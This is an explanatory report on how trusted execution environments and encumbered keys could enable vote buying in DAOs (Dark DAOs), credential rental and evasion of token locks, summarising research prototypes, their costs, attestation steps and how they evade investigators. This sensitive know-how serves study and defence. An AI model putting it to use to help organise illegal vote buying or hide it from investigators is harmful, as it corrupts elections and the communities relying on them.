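# Collusion, Bribery and Vote Buying Through Trusted Execution Environments

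## What a vote buyer needs and what an enclave provides

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a processor whose code and data the hardware shields even from the machine's owner. The processor can also issue a signed statement of which program the enclave is running, which a stranger can check remotely. Companies use enclaves to process private data on rented computers, and media distributors use them to stop customers from copying films. Together, these features let people who distrust each other make agreements that neither can break, including dishonest ones. Since 2018, a group of researchers centred on Cornell Tech has worked out how enclaves could be used to trade votes and other credentials. Their most complete design is the Dark DAO, a hidden, self-enforcing organization that buys votes or coordinates their use.

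### Why votes are hard to buy

People have sold their votes for as little as a glass of beer, but vote buying seldom grows into a working market. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 post by Philip Daian and co-authors on the research blog Hacking Distributed, gives three reasons. Vote buying is usually a crime, and in the United States it is a federal one. The secret ballot keeps the buyer from checking how the seller voted, so the seller can take the payment and vote as she likes. The seller also can't be sure of being paid, because a buyer who already has the vote can keep the money.

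A voter who complies before being paid may never get the money, and a buyer who pays first may not get the vote. Lawful traders manage this risk with contracts, courts and escrow agents, but the parties to a bribe cannot sue each other, and any middleman is a potential witness. The difficulty grows with the number of voters, and Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) note in *DAO Decentralization* that large-scale vote buying under a secret ballot would cost too much to coordinate and would leave a trail. A vote buyer therefore needs a way to check compliance without seeing the ballot, a way to make his promise to pay believable, and enough secrecy to avoid detection by the police.

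### What an enclave guarantees

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), a paper on agents that can commit themselves to forget, lists the three properties that matter. Confidentiality means that no person or software outside the enclave, including the operating system, can read its contents. Integrity means that no outside person or software can alter the program or its data while it runs. Remote attestation is a signed statement that proves to a distant party that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave.

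Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that current server chips keep memory confidential by encrypting it with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) never hold. The chips protect the memory's integrity with hardware that detects attempts to replay, corrupt or remap it.

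An enclave does not guarantee availability. In AMD's threat model, as described in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), the cloud provider can run malicious software, attach malicious devices and misconfigure the machine, but is still relied on to keep it running. An enclave's owner therefore cannot look inside it but can shut it down, which matters to a vote buyer.

### One attestation, from chip key to remote check

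*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, names the parties to attestation. An Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises the Evidence, and a Relying Party uses that appraisal to decide whether to trust the Attester. *TrustMee* (2026) restates that the Verifier also needs input from Endorsers and from providers of reference values against which it compares the Evidence. In the AMD system that Powell describes, AMD is the Endorser, and a person who wants to know what a machine is running can act as both Verifier and Relying Party.

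The chain starts with a secret unique to each chip. A small security processor on the chip combines this secret with the version numbers of its own firmware to derive a signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. AMD certifies this key through a chain that leads back to its root certificate. A signature made with the key therefore identifies one chip and its reported firmware versions.

Next comes the program. When the hypervisor starts a protected virtual machine, it hands over the initial memory page by page, and for each page the security processor updates a running digest (the formula is slightly simplified):

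LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and changing even one bit of any page changes the final hash. The hypervisor loads the program, but it cannot substitute another without changing that hash.

Once the program is running, it generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key into a 64-byte field that the security processor copies into the report without interpreting it. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* documents a commercial product, built on these chips, that adds a nonce to the same field. A nonce is a value that the remote party has just chosen, and its presence shows that nobody is replaying an old report. The security processor then signs the whole report, which includes the digest, the firmware versions, the configuration (such as whether the owner may debug the machine) and the program's own field.

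The remote party now checks that the signature leads back to AMD's root, that the firmware is recent enough to contain the security fixes he cares about, and that the digest matches the program he expected. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* takes customers through the signature check, which includes fetching the chip's certificate from an AMD server. If all three checks pass, he confirms that the public key the program sent with the report matches the hash in the report. He can then encrypt a message to that key, and only the program he checked can read it.

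A digest identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Someone still has to read the source code, confirm that it compiles to that digest, and decide whether its rules are acceptable. The two parties to a corrupt deal can do this as well as anyone else.

### The hardware in use in 2026

Among the long-standing products, Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV family protect a whole virtual machine. AMD added integrity protection with SEV-SNP, which its server processors have supported since 2021. Arm's TrustZone isolates code on phones and small devices, and Amazon rents out its own Nitro Enclaves.

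Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, gained enclave protection later and in stages. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the first widely sold GPU to offer it, NVIDIA's H100. The H100 needs an enclave on the main processor and encrypts the traffic between the two, but it leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, protects both. Asad and Grunseid measured how much this protection slows a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on. A well-configured language model lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, a badly configured one lost 30 to 40%, and training across all eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the result, and they did not audit security.

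NVIDIA claims that its Rubin platform has the first enclave to span a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in January 2026, and the encrypted boundary contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), AMD said in November 2026 that its processors host Google's TPU 8tx, which AMD described as the first of Google's own AI chips in the cloud with confidential computing in hardware.

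A program that holds a key and signs ballots needs almost no computing power, so processors from 2021 or earlier can run it easily. Newer machines matter when a party to the deal is an AI model, because the whole model can now run inside the trusted execution environment.

### DAOs, token votes and secret contracts

Most research on selling votes through enclaves concerns votes on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and carries out its rules without a trusted operator. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that governs shared funds or software by voting and records the votes through smart contracts or signed messages. Austgen and colleagues put the combined treasuries of all DAOs above $17 billion in November 2023, almost double the figure a year earlier.

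Most DAOs weight votes by the number of tokens a member holds. Ownership is often lopsided, so a few large holders, called whales, commonly decide the result. A briber who can win a vote by bribing a few whales has little use for a system that recruits thousands of strangers. For this reason, Austgen and colleagues treated the Dark DAO in 2023 as a realistic future threat and not a current one.

Casting a vote through a smart contract costs a transaction fee. Many DAOs avoid the fee by voting on Snapshot, a website that hosted more than 28,000 voting spaces in late 2023. A member signs a ballot with the private key that controls her tokens and sends it to the site. Snapshot typically counts the tokens she held when the proposal was created. When voting closes, it publishes the signed ballots. This lets every voter confirm that her ballot was included, but it also lets a briber read the ballots.

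An ordinary smart contract cannot keep a private key secret, because every computer in the network executes the contract on the same data. A secret contract avoids this problem by running inside enclaves. Austgen and colleagues built their prototype on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs programs written for Ethereum, the most popular blockchain for DAOs, entirely within enclaves. A contract on Sapphire can generate a key, hold it and sign with it without revealing anything about it to the network's operators. However, the sender and recipient of every Sapphire transaction are public, and because the data is stored outside the enclave, the pattern of reads and writes can leak information.

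### Receipts and coercion

Cryptographers designing electronic elections faced the problem of vote selling before blockchains existed. Early schemes could leave the voter with cryptographic proof of how she had voted, and Benaloh and Tuinstra pointed out that a vote buyer would pay for such a receipt. They proposed receipt-freeness, which requires that a voting scheme give the voter nothing she could use to prove to someone else how she voted.

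Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson then showed that receipt-freeness is too weak, because a coercer without a receipt can still order the voter to stay at home, or demand her key and vote in her place. Coercion resistance is a stronger property that includes receipt-freeness. It means that a coercer who orders a voter to vote a certain way, abstain or hand over her key cannot tell whether she obeyed.

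Kelkar, Babel and colleagues write in *Complete Knowledge* that coercion-resistant voting schemes work in one of two ways. In some, an authority sends the voter her key over a channel that nobody can tap, and she can give a coercer a convincing fake. Others let her vote again later to override the ballot she cast under pressure. Both require the voter to be free to act against the buyer's wishes once he has stopped watching. An enclave can take away that freedom if it generates her key and never reveals it to her. The key is then encumbered, meaning that its apparent owner can use it only as a program allows. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that coercion-resistant schemes fail against such keys.

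### What changes for the buyer, the seller and the law

A vote buyer first needs assurance that the seller will vote as agreed. On Snapshot and in most DAOs, ballots are not secret, so the buyer can look up the vote and needs an enclave only to stop the seller from changing it before voting closes. Where ballots are secret, the buyer can rely on the enclave's integrity and attestation to check, before the vote, the program that holds the voting key. In an example from Kelkar and colleagues, Alice's key sits in an enclave that will sign a ballot only for Bob, and Mallory, a briber, can verify this remotely. Alice can still unplug the machine, so Mallory knows only that her key will vote for Bob or not at all. Even if she unplugs it, the other candidates cannot get her vote. A network of enclaves that no single owner could shut down would reduce the risk that the vote is never cast.

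The seller has the same problem with payment, and the same two properties address it. The buyer locks the bribe in a program that pays once the vote is cast, and the seller checks the program before committing. She also wants to be sure that selling her vote does not give the buyer access to her money, since one key often controls both. The Hacking Distributed post describes an enclave wallet that lets the buyer force the signature "I Vote A" but does not let him spend her money.

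Where votes are public, a vote buyer can make this exchange without an enclave. The post includes working code for an ordinary smart contract that takes deposits, votes with them as programmed and returns them with a share of the bribe fund. But anyone could probably count the purchased votes afterwards, and people with an interest in the health of the blockchain could try to censor the contract. In such systems, an enclave mostly adds confidentiality.

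Confidentiality affects the remaining obstacle, criminal law, only indirectly, by making offenders harder to identify. Vote buying is still illegal wherever it was before, and Daian and co-authors claim only "(some) cover" from pseudonyms and tangled jurisdictions. Their point about crime concerns political elections, and whether the same statutes apply to a vote among token holders is a separate legal question.

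The result of the vote also stays public. A vote buyer wants a particular outcome, which appears in the tally, the treasury's next payment or the token's price. At least part of the offer is public too, since a buyer who wants thousands of sellers has to advertise. For this reason, the prototype by Austgen and colleagues makes the sizes of the bribes on offer public, which gives an outsider an upper limit on how much buying has taken place.

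### Undetectable by whom

Writers on Dark DAOs often call them opaque or undetectable, and the word covers at least four claims of very different strength.

Concealment from other voters is the easiest of these to support. Austgen and colleagues define opacity to mean that participants look the same on the blockchain as any other holders of the credential. *Liquefaction* (2024), which describes a general platform for encumbered keys, claims transactions "without on-chain traces and with minimal off-chain visibility". Minimal visibility still leaves some information exposed, including the public list of senders and recipients on Sapphire.

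Vote buying is harder to conceal from the organizers of the vote, because they receive the ballots directly and can enter the market under a false name. Austgen and colleagues worked out that an investigator posing as a briber would learn the addresses behind the votes she buys and the number of those votes. She would learn nothing about votes that other people buy beyond the advertised offers. She would also pay for each piece of information, and her money would subsidize the market she is investigating.

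The 2018 post goes further and imagines a cartel hidden from the briber and even from its own creator. The enclaves would quietly enrol members until their combined holdings reached a secret threshold. If they never reached it, no one would need to know of the attempt. In the 2023 prototype, by contrast, the briber receives signed ballots and can read the sellers' addresses from them. Austgen and colleagues suggest that an enclave could hide the addresses from the briber by submitting the ballots itself, but Sapphire did not directly support the kind of connection this requires.

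Neither the post nor the prototype is presented as secure against an investigator who can seize machines, which is the most demanding test. If the hardware resists attack (a large assumption, given its record), a seized enclave yields only encrypted memory. Outside the enclave there is ordinary evidence: the seller's messages, the account she uses to manage her encumbered wallet, and the money that arrived after the vote. Attestation can also leave traces. An AMD report carries a unique chip identifier, and a checker must send that identifier to AMD's server to fetch the matching certificate, unless the host has stored a copy for him. A court order to AMD or the cloud company might connect the chip to a customer. Austgen and colleagues exclude from their model both weaknesses in the enclave platform and the matching of Sapphire traffic with votes, which an investigator with a warrant would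 be best placed to exploit.

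## How an encumbered key makes a vote saleable

### The plain contract and its visibility

The simplest program for buying votes takes custody of the voters' coins until the vote is over. Daian and co-authors wrote one for their Hacking Distributed post and aimed it at CarbonVote, a poll of people who hold Ether, Ethereum's currency. A holder voted by sending a transaction to either a yes address or a no address. The CarbonVote website then added up the balances of the accounts on each side. Holders could vote again until the poll closed, and only their last vote counted.

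Because of this freedom, a briber could pay for a yes vote that the seller later changes to no. The contract prevents this by holding the coins itself. A seller deposits her Ether and receives one VOTECOIN token for each coin. At the end of the poll, the contract votes yes with all the coins it holds, and holders can then redeem each VOTECOIN for one of the original coins. Anyone can contribute to the pool that funds the bribes. The contract can even pay sellers at the start, because they can no longer use the locked coins to vote any other way.

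A seller who doesn't want to wait for her Ether can sell her VOTECOIN to someone who doesn't care about the result. The new owner collects the Ether later, and the vote stays committed no matter who holds the token.

The contract is public, so anyone can read in its code how it will vote, see from its balance how many votes it controls, and trace the deposits to the accounts that made them. Opponents have time to organize a counter-bribe or press the people running the vote to disregard those ballots. The sellers also lose the use of their coins while the poll is open.

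### The enclave cartel of 2018

In the more ambitious design in the same post, the seller keeps her coins but holds them in a wallet program that runs in an enclave on her own machine. The briber specifies the program, but the seller can inspect and compile it herself. It works like an ordinary wallet, except that it votes as the briber wants when a preset condition occurs. She can move her money out of it, but she then forfeits the bribe.

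On the briber's side, a network of enclaves keeps a shared record of who has joined. The wallet proves by attestation that it is running the agreed program and reports its balance, while the network proves that its own program will pay. When the vote ends, the network pays every member who has neither moved her coins nor changed her vote by publishing a Merkle root, a single hash that commits it to the whole list of payments. Each seller can prove that she is on the list without revealing the rest. But if she claims her money on a public blockchain, observers can see the claim, so the payment is a weak point in the scheme's secrecy.

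The membership record stays inside the enclaves, so the cartel can hide its size even from its founders. When the cartel's holdings reach the secret activation threshold, the wallets vote together. Daian and co-authors expected small holders to join readily, since turnout in blockchain votes is very low and a person who thinks her vote makes no difference loses nothing by selling it.

A cartel of this kind doesn't need a briber. Its members could pool enough voting power to damage a currency, bet on a fall in its price, carry out the attack and share the profit. If they gathered in the open, traders would see the cartel growing and the price would fall before the members placed their bets. The post therefore proposes warning the members with messages that they can verify but could also have forged, so a member who leaked a warning could not prove to an outsider that it was real.

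A cartel whose size is secret can also do damage even if it has bought few votes. Someone who expects to lose an election could run a cartel in his opponent's favour and then expose it to discredit the result. Austgen and colleagues add that a Dark DAO could undermine trust in a vote just by existing, and that its operator could choose to prove one alarming fact, such as the DAO's control of at least 10% of the tokens.

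Unlike the plain contract, the cartel was only a design in 2018. Daian and co-authors pointed out that the software would need a licence from Intel, which was unlikely to license malicious software, and that flaws in the chips or a hidden backdoor in the wallet could undermine the scheme.

### Three properties of a Dark DAO

The 2018 definition of a Dark DAO covered only cartels that secretly buy votes on a blockchain. In 2023, Austgen and colleagues widened it to any DAO designed to corrupt a system of credentials, whether people use those credentials to vote or for something else. Their definition requires three properties.

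- Opacity: on the blockchain, participants look like any other holders of the credential, so outsiders cannot count them either.
- Fair exchange: once a seller commits to an offer, the briber gets the agreed use of her credential and she gets the bribe.
- Bounded scope: the seller gives up nothing beyond the credential she committed and costs agreed in advance, such as transaction fees.

Exchanging access to a voting key for money can be unfair even when both parties deliver what they promised, because the seller can cancel the key before the briber uses it, leaving him without a vote. Austgen and colleagues therefore suggest defining fairness over the whole history of the target system. The two parties agree in advance on a set of acceptable histories 𝒯, and the exchange is fair if the actual sequence of states T = (S₁, S₂, …) belongs to 𝒯. They left the full formal treatment to later work,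 so the prototype has only an informal security argument.

A seller who gives a briber only one signature on one kind of message risks much less than one who hands over her key, so she will probably accept a smaller bribe.

### One vote through an encumbered key

To get all three properties, Austgen and colleagues used a key-encumbered wallet, a secret contract on Oasis Sapphire that creates keys and signs messages with them under fixed rules. Nobody receives a key, not even the person whose tokens it controls. She asks the wallet for signatures from a separate, ordinary account. On Ethereum, her encumbered address looks like any other.

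An encumbrance policy is a program that controls who may obtain which signatures. In the prototype, one policy covers every message intended for Snapshot. After enrolling in it, the owner can no longer sign a ballot just by requesting a signature. For each proposal, she must either unlock the right to vote, which lets her sign any ballot on that proposal, or assign the right to another program, such as the Dark DAO contract.

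Suppose she assigns her vote on proposal 41. Let M be the set of messages that count as ballots on that proposal, and let Σ be the set of messages that her key has already signed. The pseudocode that accompanies the prototype comes down to three rules:

- The wallet accepts the sale only if Σ ∩ M = ∅, meaning that the key has not yet signed any ballot on proposal 41. The briber must also have deposited enough to pay her.
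- After the sale, the seller can obtain a signature on a message m only if m ∉ M.
- The briber can obtain a signature on m only if m ∈ M.

The seller loses her vote on proposal 41 when she accepts the bribe, which may be days before anyone casts the ballot. From then on she cannot change the vote, and she cannot take the key to another program because she does not hold it. The briber cannot request a token transfer or a ballot on proposal 42. In the pseudocode, the seller receives her payment on acceptance. This is safe for the briber because his right to the signature no longer depends on her. He collects the signed ballot and submits it to Snapshot.

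The seller can still use her key for everything else, such as trading, using other applications, and voting on other proposals or selling those votes to a different Dark DAO. She can usually sell the tokens too, because Snapshot typically counts what a voter held when the proposal was created. In the 2018 design, by contrast, a member received no payment if she moved her coins before the poll closed.

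Snapshot's counting rule also limits the market. A briber cannot rely on an existing wallet, because its owner may have kept a copy of the key. The owner has to move her tokens to a new, encumbered address before the proposal is created, or her voting power for that proposal will stay with the old key. A briber who starts recruiting after a controversial proposal appears can therefore buy votes only from people who already keep their tokens in encumbered wallets. Votes delegated to the seller are less reliable purchases, because Snapshot lets members override their delegates.

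The contract can attach other conditions to payment, as long as it can check them from a blockchain's public record. Austgen and colleagues describe bribes that sellers receive only if the briber's side wins, and campaigns that pay out when a particular person gains a privileged post, such as a seat on the committee that spends a DAO's funds. A campaign could also reward people for recruiting new sellers.

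### What the prototype costs to use

The prototype shows that transaction fees are not a serious obstacle. Austgen and colleagues priced them on October 27, 2023, when ROSE, the currency of the Oasis network, was worth about five cents.

| Transaction | Who needs it | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Create an encumbered account | Each seller, once | $0.00123 |
| Enrol in the Snapshot policy | Each seller, once | $0.00075 |
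| Enter the Dark DAO | Each seller, for every bribe | $0.00086 |
| Claim the bribe | Each seller, for every bribe | $0.00044 |
| Publish the Snapshot policy | Once for everybody | $0.01314 |
| Publish the Dark DAO contract | The briber, for every proposal | $0.00873 |

A seller pays $0.00328, about a third of a cent, to take a first bribe and $0.0013 to take each later one. The briber's contract costs less than a cent, and Austgen and colleagues say making it reusable would be easy. The dollar figures vary with the price of ROSE, but even if that price increased a hundredfold, a first-time seller would pay about 33 cents.

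The table leaves out the cost of moving tokens to the encumbered address. The same paper's estimates for another version of the system put this at about $1.42 on Ethereum at the time, more than 400 times the Sapphire fees. The table also leaves out the bribes and the work of finding sellers, which are likely to make up most of the briber's spending.

Developers don't need to know how enclaves work to build such a system. The prototype is written in Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts, and Sapphire manages the enclaves. Using Sapphire also removes the licensing obstacle that Daian and co-authors foresaw, at least in its original form, because the Dark DAO is an ordinary program on a network whose enclaves are already running.

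### What the security analysis assumes

Austgen and colleagues assume an ideal enclave. They exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or memory use, and mistakes in how Oasis set up the network. They also exclude attempts to match Sapphire traffic with votes, which they suggest random delays would make harder.

The seller depends on these assumptions as much as the briber does. If an attacker extracts an encumbered key, the limits on its use no longer apply, and he can take the seller's tokens as well as the vote. An attacker who could read the whole contract would also learn who had sold their votes.

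The analysis also assumes that Sapphire executes programs correctly and stays available. An outage in the last hours of a vote could leave the briber without the ballots he had paid for. A permanent shutdown would leave the sellers' tokens at addresses whose keys nobody could use. A seller therefore has to trust Sapphire with all the tokens in her wallet, even though she is selling only a vote.

### Ballots signed in advance

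An encumbered wallet can control what a key signs in the future, but it cannot revoke a signature that already exists. Suppose a DAO's ballots say only "vote for Alice", and the wallet's owner plans to enrol in a policy that will restrict this message. She can sign the message first and keep the signature. After enrolling, she sells her vote to a supporter of Bob and submits the old ballot. If the platform lets voters change their votes, she can wait until the buyer has voted and then override him. Either way, the buyer loses the vote he paid for, even though the wallet enforced the policy correctly.

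Austgen and colleagues describe three ways to prevent an owner from selling a vote after signing a conflicting ballot. One is to apply the policy from the moment the wallet creates the key, so the owner can never sign freely. Another is for the wallet to record every message it signs and reject a sale if the record contains a conflicting ballot. The condition Σ ∩ M = ∅ performs this check. This method is expensive for the owner, who must pay a fee to record each signature, including those unrelated to voting.

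The third relies on ballots that nobody could have written in advance. Each Snapshot ballot contains a hash computed from the proposal's exact title, text and creation time. The owner cannot guess this hash before the proposal exists, and so has nothing to sign. A random number in the ballot would serve the same purpose. If a policy can also verify when a proposal was created, it can limit its restrictions to ballots on proposals created after the owner enrolled.

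Unpredictable ballots are good practice because they tie each signature to one proposal, but they also make a vote safer to buy. If a DAO switched to predictable ballots, sellers could cheat bribers who relied on the third method. The switch would not help against wallets whose keys had been encumbered since their creation.

### The Lite version

In the basic prototype, a seller has to open a special wallet, find an offer and enrol in the right policies. Austgen and colleagues thought this would put off ordinary token holders, so they built a second system, Dark DAO Lite, which is easier to use but less secret. It splits a DAO token into the right to vote and ownership of the asset.

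A holder deposits her DAO tokens at a fresh Ethereum address whose key the Dark DAO contract controls. On Ethereum, the deposit looks like an ordinary transfer. In return, she can have the system issue her the same number of DD tokens, which represent ownership of the deposited tokens and a share of any bribes but carry no vote. She can keep the DD tokens, sell them on an ordinary exchange, or later redeem them for DAO tokens.

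The voting rights go into a common pool. When the DAO publishes a proposal, bribers can bid for the pool, and the highest bidder decides how to cast all of its votes. VOTECOIN was similar but tied to one answer in one poll, whereas the holder of a DD token keeps earning bribes from one proposal to the next without doing anything.

Someone first has to convert DAO tokens into DD tokens. At October 2023 prices, depositing DAO tokens and issuing DD tokens cost about $4.16 in fees, and redemption cost about $3.63. The conversion also takes some technical knowledge, including how to use Sapphire, so Austgen and colleagues expected arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price differences) to do it and sell the DD tokens on exchanges. They argued that a DD token should be worth at least as much as a DAO token minus the cost of redemption, since anyone can make the exchange. Holders who never vote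 should then prefer DD tokens, which pay them. The argument depends on buyers trusting the contract and on a market large enough for them to resell.

The tradable token weakens secrecy. The supply of DD tokens is public, so anyone can see how many votes are for sale. A person who redeems DD tokens also learns the address that held the DAO tokens he receives, which someone else may have funded. The prototype releases the oldest deposits first and can impose a waiting period, which makes collecting addresses this way harder but not impossible. The winner of an auction learns more, because he receives signed ballots from every account in the pool. The Lite version makes the scale of vote buying almost as visible as a plain contract would, but it still hides most sellers from a casual observer.

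### A route without special hardware

A key can also be encumbered without an enclave. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from secrets that none of them reveals to the others. When they use it for a signing key, each party holds one share of the key and they sign messages together. According to Help Net Security's *How to eliminate the weak link in public cloud-based multi-party computation*, the main advantage for people who store digital assets this way is that no complete key ever exists.

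Addition is enough to show how this works. Let the key be a number k, and let two parties hold random-looking shares k₁ and k₂ such that k = k₁ + k₂, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime number. Neither share reveals anything about k. In a Schnorr signature, one of the standard types, the signer calculates

s = r + e·k

where r is a secret number used only once and e is a hash that depends on the message. If the parties also hold shares of r, the first calculates s₁ = r₁ + e·k₁ and the second s₂ = r₂ + e·k₂. The sum of the two is s, a valid signature, and neither party has seen k.

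Ordinary Ethereum accounts use a different kind of signature, which requires multiplying secrets. The parties cannot do this separately, each using only its own shares, so they have to exchange encrypted intermediate results. *Comparison of encrypted control approaches and tutorial on dynamic systems* (2022), a control engineering tutorial, works through such a multiplication between two parties. They communicate several times for each step, so the method is slower than an enclave that does all the work in one place.

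In the version sketched in the Hacking Distributed post, the briber and the seller create a shared key and use it to sign two transactions, a yes vote and a payment that returns the seller's coins after the vote. The seller moves her coins to the shared address only once she holds the signed payment. Neither of them can use the key alone, so the seller cannot change the vote and the briber cannot take the coins unless the other agrees.

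She also cannot use the coins for anything else unless the briber cooperates, so this simple version lacks bounded scope. A committee could hold the briber's share and automatically approve every request except a forbidden ballot, but the seller and the briber would then have to trust the committee. As the control tutorial stresses, multiparty computation assumes that the parties do not collude. If enough committee members side with the seller, she can vote as she likes. Dishonest members can also steal her coins if the scheme gives the committee enough shares to sign without her.

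Multiparty computation replaces trust in a chip maker with trust in a committee of people or companies. A flaw in one processor model need not break the scheme. But strangers need some reason other than a chip's attestation to believe that the committee is honest, and its members could become witnesses. Austgen and colleagues considered enclaves more practical, partly because existing hardware was sufficient for their prototype.

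### Publication, and the search for real cases

Austgen and colleagues published the code of the wallet and the basic Dark DAO. They judged the short-term threat to be limited because whales still dominated most DAOs, and they wanted to give DAOs a clear demonstration of the danger and time to develop defences, such as requiring voters to prove complete knowledge of their keys. The code also had legitimate uses. For example, ConstitutionDAO had raised money in public to bid at an auction and lost, apparently because rivals could see its budget. An encumbered treasury could have kept that budget confidential.

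Their reassurance depends on how DAOs distribute power, since they thought the difficulty of the technology was unlikely to deter an attacker. A DAO that spreads its votes among many members would lose this protection, and the published code would still be available.

Searches of the web and research preprints in October 2026 found no report of a live Dark DAO. The basic version is designed to leave few public traces, so a small one could easily have escaped notice. A large one would have to advertise its bribes, and the Lite version's token would trade publicly, so either would be harder to miss. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) still describes confidential vote buying as possible "in principle", and cites Votium as an active marketplace where smart contracts handle the purchases openly.

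Votes are already traded openly on a large scale, which suggests why bribers may not yet need secrecy. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* reports that the service Hidden Hand processed $35 million in bribes, and that holders delegated 19 million Arbitrum DAO tokens to LobbyFi, a service that leases out voting power. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* describes how little a buyer could pay for influence. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* also observes that buying proxy votes in companies is increasingly legal, and that the same may hold for DAOs. Hiding a purchase that is legal and that nobody stops takes extra effort for little benefit.

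An attacker can also buy tokens instead of votes. In July 2026, according to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous attacker spent $4.4 million on just over 1% of the circulating supply of BONK, a cryptocurrency, and voted to send the DAO's treasury, then worth about $19.3 million, to their own wallet. Votes from seven wallets decided the outcome, while 18,000 members did not vote. Turnout was so low that the attacker didn't need to secretly buy votes from other holders.

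Key encumbrance has moved into commercial software. Oasis' *Privana* presents a practical implementation of *Liquefaction*, the general platform for encumbered keys. Oasis' *Key Encumbrance & Programmable Policies for Onchain Apps* describes vaults for decentralized finance in which an enclave holds the key and a policy engine controls which transactions it may sign. Oasis markets these products for managing assets, and they are not evidence of vote buying. But they make ordinary users more likely to keep tokens in encumbered wallets before any briber approaches them, as Snapshot's counting rule requires of a seller.

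## What else can be rented: identities, locked assets and credentials

An encumbered wallet lets its owner sell a vote by controlling who can obtain which signatures, and people on a blockchain sign for many things besides votes. *Liquefaction* presents a wallet platform that can rent out, share or pool almost any right that comes with an address. The platform undermines what the paper calls the Single-Entity Address-Ownership assumption, that one person or organization controls each address. The assumption has been reasonable because anyone who shares a private key can lose everything it controls. Encumbrance removes that danger, so people who distrust each other can share an address.

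An ordinary smart contract can also hold an asset for several owners, but it does so publicly. Soulbound tokens serve as identity documents that one person holds permanently. To prevent people from sharing them through a contract, issuers typically send them only to addresses that aren't contracts. An encumbered address passes that check because it looks like any other personal address.

### How one address serves several people

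Each wallet on the platform has a policy, which is a function of the player P who asks for a signature, the message m and the current state st:

Γ(P, m, st) → {0, 1}

The wallet signs if the result is 1. The state includes what the key has signed before, facts from the blockchain, and anything the player supplies with the request. One player might therefore have the right to trade from an address for a week while another keeps the right to vote with it.

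A second function, β, determines whether a player may replace the current policy with a new one. Players can therefore transfer rights without moving the asset to another address. Before paying, a buyer can have the wallet confirm that the seller has access to the signatures she is offering.

Badly written policies could give two people claims on the same asset. If policies were arbitrary programs, no general procedure could find every such conflict, so the platform limits what policies can express. The limits also make policies easier to understand. For example, a person who lends an asset knows that she will regain control after a fixed time, whatever else happens.

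A renter can sublet his access to a wallet by encumbering the key he uses to log in, then dividing his rights among other people. The wallet cannot detect this, but it could prevent it by requiring proof that he has complete knowledge of his login key. Without such proof, even a full list of the wallet's registered users could leave out the people actually using the address.

*Liquefaction* reports a working version that runs on Oasis Sapphire and can control addresses on other blockchains, including Ethereum. Unlike the voting wallet that Austgen and colleagues built in 2023, it is designed to survive Sapphire outages and even a shutdown of Sapphire. That would remove one of the larger risks of keeping savings in such a wallet. The platform also keeps an owner from learning anything private about what her renters do, so she might be unable to help an investigator.

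### Rules that depend on who holds the key

Projects often distribute tokens that the recipients cannot transfer until a set date. A recipient with an encumbered address can sell the tokens on the first day by giving the buyer the right to sign transfers from that address once the lock ends. Until then, the blockchain still shows the tokens at the recipient's address. If the lock was meant to give a founder a stake in the project's future, the sale defeats that purpose without any public sign.

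Other rules fail in a similar way:

| Right or rule | Assumption behind it | What the owner can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Locked tokens | The recipient bears the risk until the lock ends | Ownership now, with the transfer to follow |
| Trading discounts for loyal customers | The loyal customer makes the trades | Trades at the lower fee |
| Soulbound tokens | One person holds the token permanently | Use of the identity document |
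| Allow lists | The approved person controls the address | Access for someone without approval |
| Airdrops (free tokens, often for past users) | The person who earned the tokens receives them | The right to receive them |
| Royalties on resale of digital art | A sale moves the work to a new address | Control of the address that holds the work |

*Liquefaction* names all of these except royalties, though this particular way of selling an airdrop is an inference. The royalty case is an inference from Kelkar and colleagues, who describe platforms that charge a royalty on resale but let an owner move a work between her own addresses for free. They warn that wallets that allow key changes could pass control to another person while appearing to have the same owner. An encumbered wallet could do the same by changing its policy.

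Blockchain analysts also rely on the assumption when they treat an address's history as one person's. *Liquefaction* lists several practices that would become easier, including hidden wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to fake demand, and pretending to have been robbed by a known criminal. Presumably, the supposed victim would send the money to an address that everyone associates with the criminal, under a policy that lets the victim take it back.

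An assessor can find the exposed rules in a system by checking every right and penalty it attaches to a key and asking what would happen if a stranger could use that key for an hour. A right is rentable if a signature is enough to exercise it and a stranger would pay for the result. Penalties matter too because a person whose own address is on a block list can rent one that isn't. A right that also requires a fresh face scan or a personal appearance is harder to rent, since the renter needs the owner's cooperation each time. *Liquefaction* does not set out this test, but the test follows from how the wallet works.

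When the owner encumbered the key also matters. An owner of ordinary tokens can move them to a new, encumbered address, so a renter need not worry about old copies of the key. She cannot move non-transferable tokens, so soulbound tokens already at ordinary addresses seem hard to rent out with any guarantee. Rights not yet issued are more exposed, because the recipients can set up encumbered addresses first.

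### Borrowed identities in quadratic voting

Quadratic voting gives each voter a weight equal to the square root of her token balance, so a whale with 100 times as many tokens as another voter has only 10 times the weight. A whale can easily defeat this by opening many accounts under false names, which is why the method needs a check that each account belongs to a different real person. Austgen and colleagues showed that a whale can defeat quadratic voting even when the identity check works perfectly.

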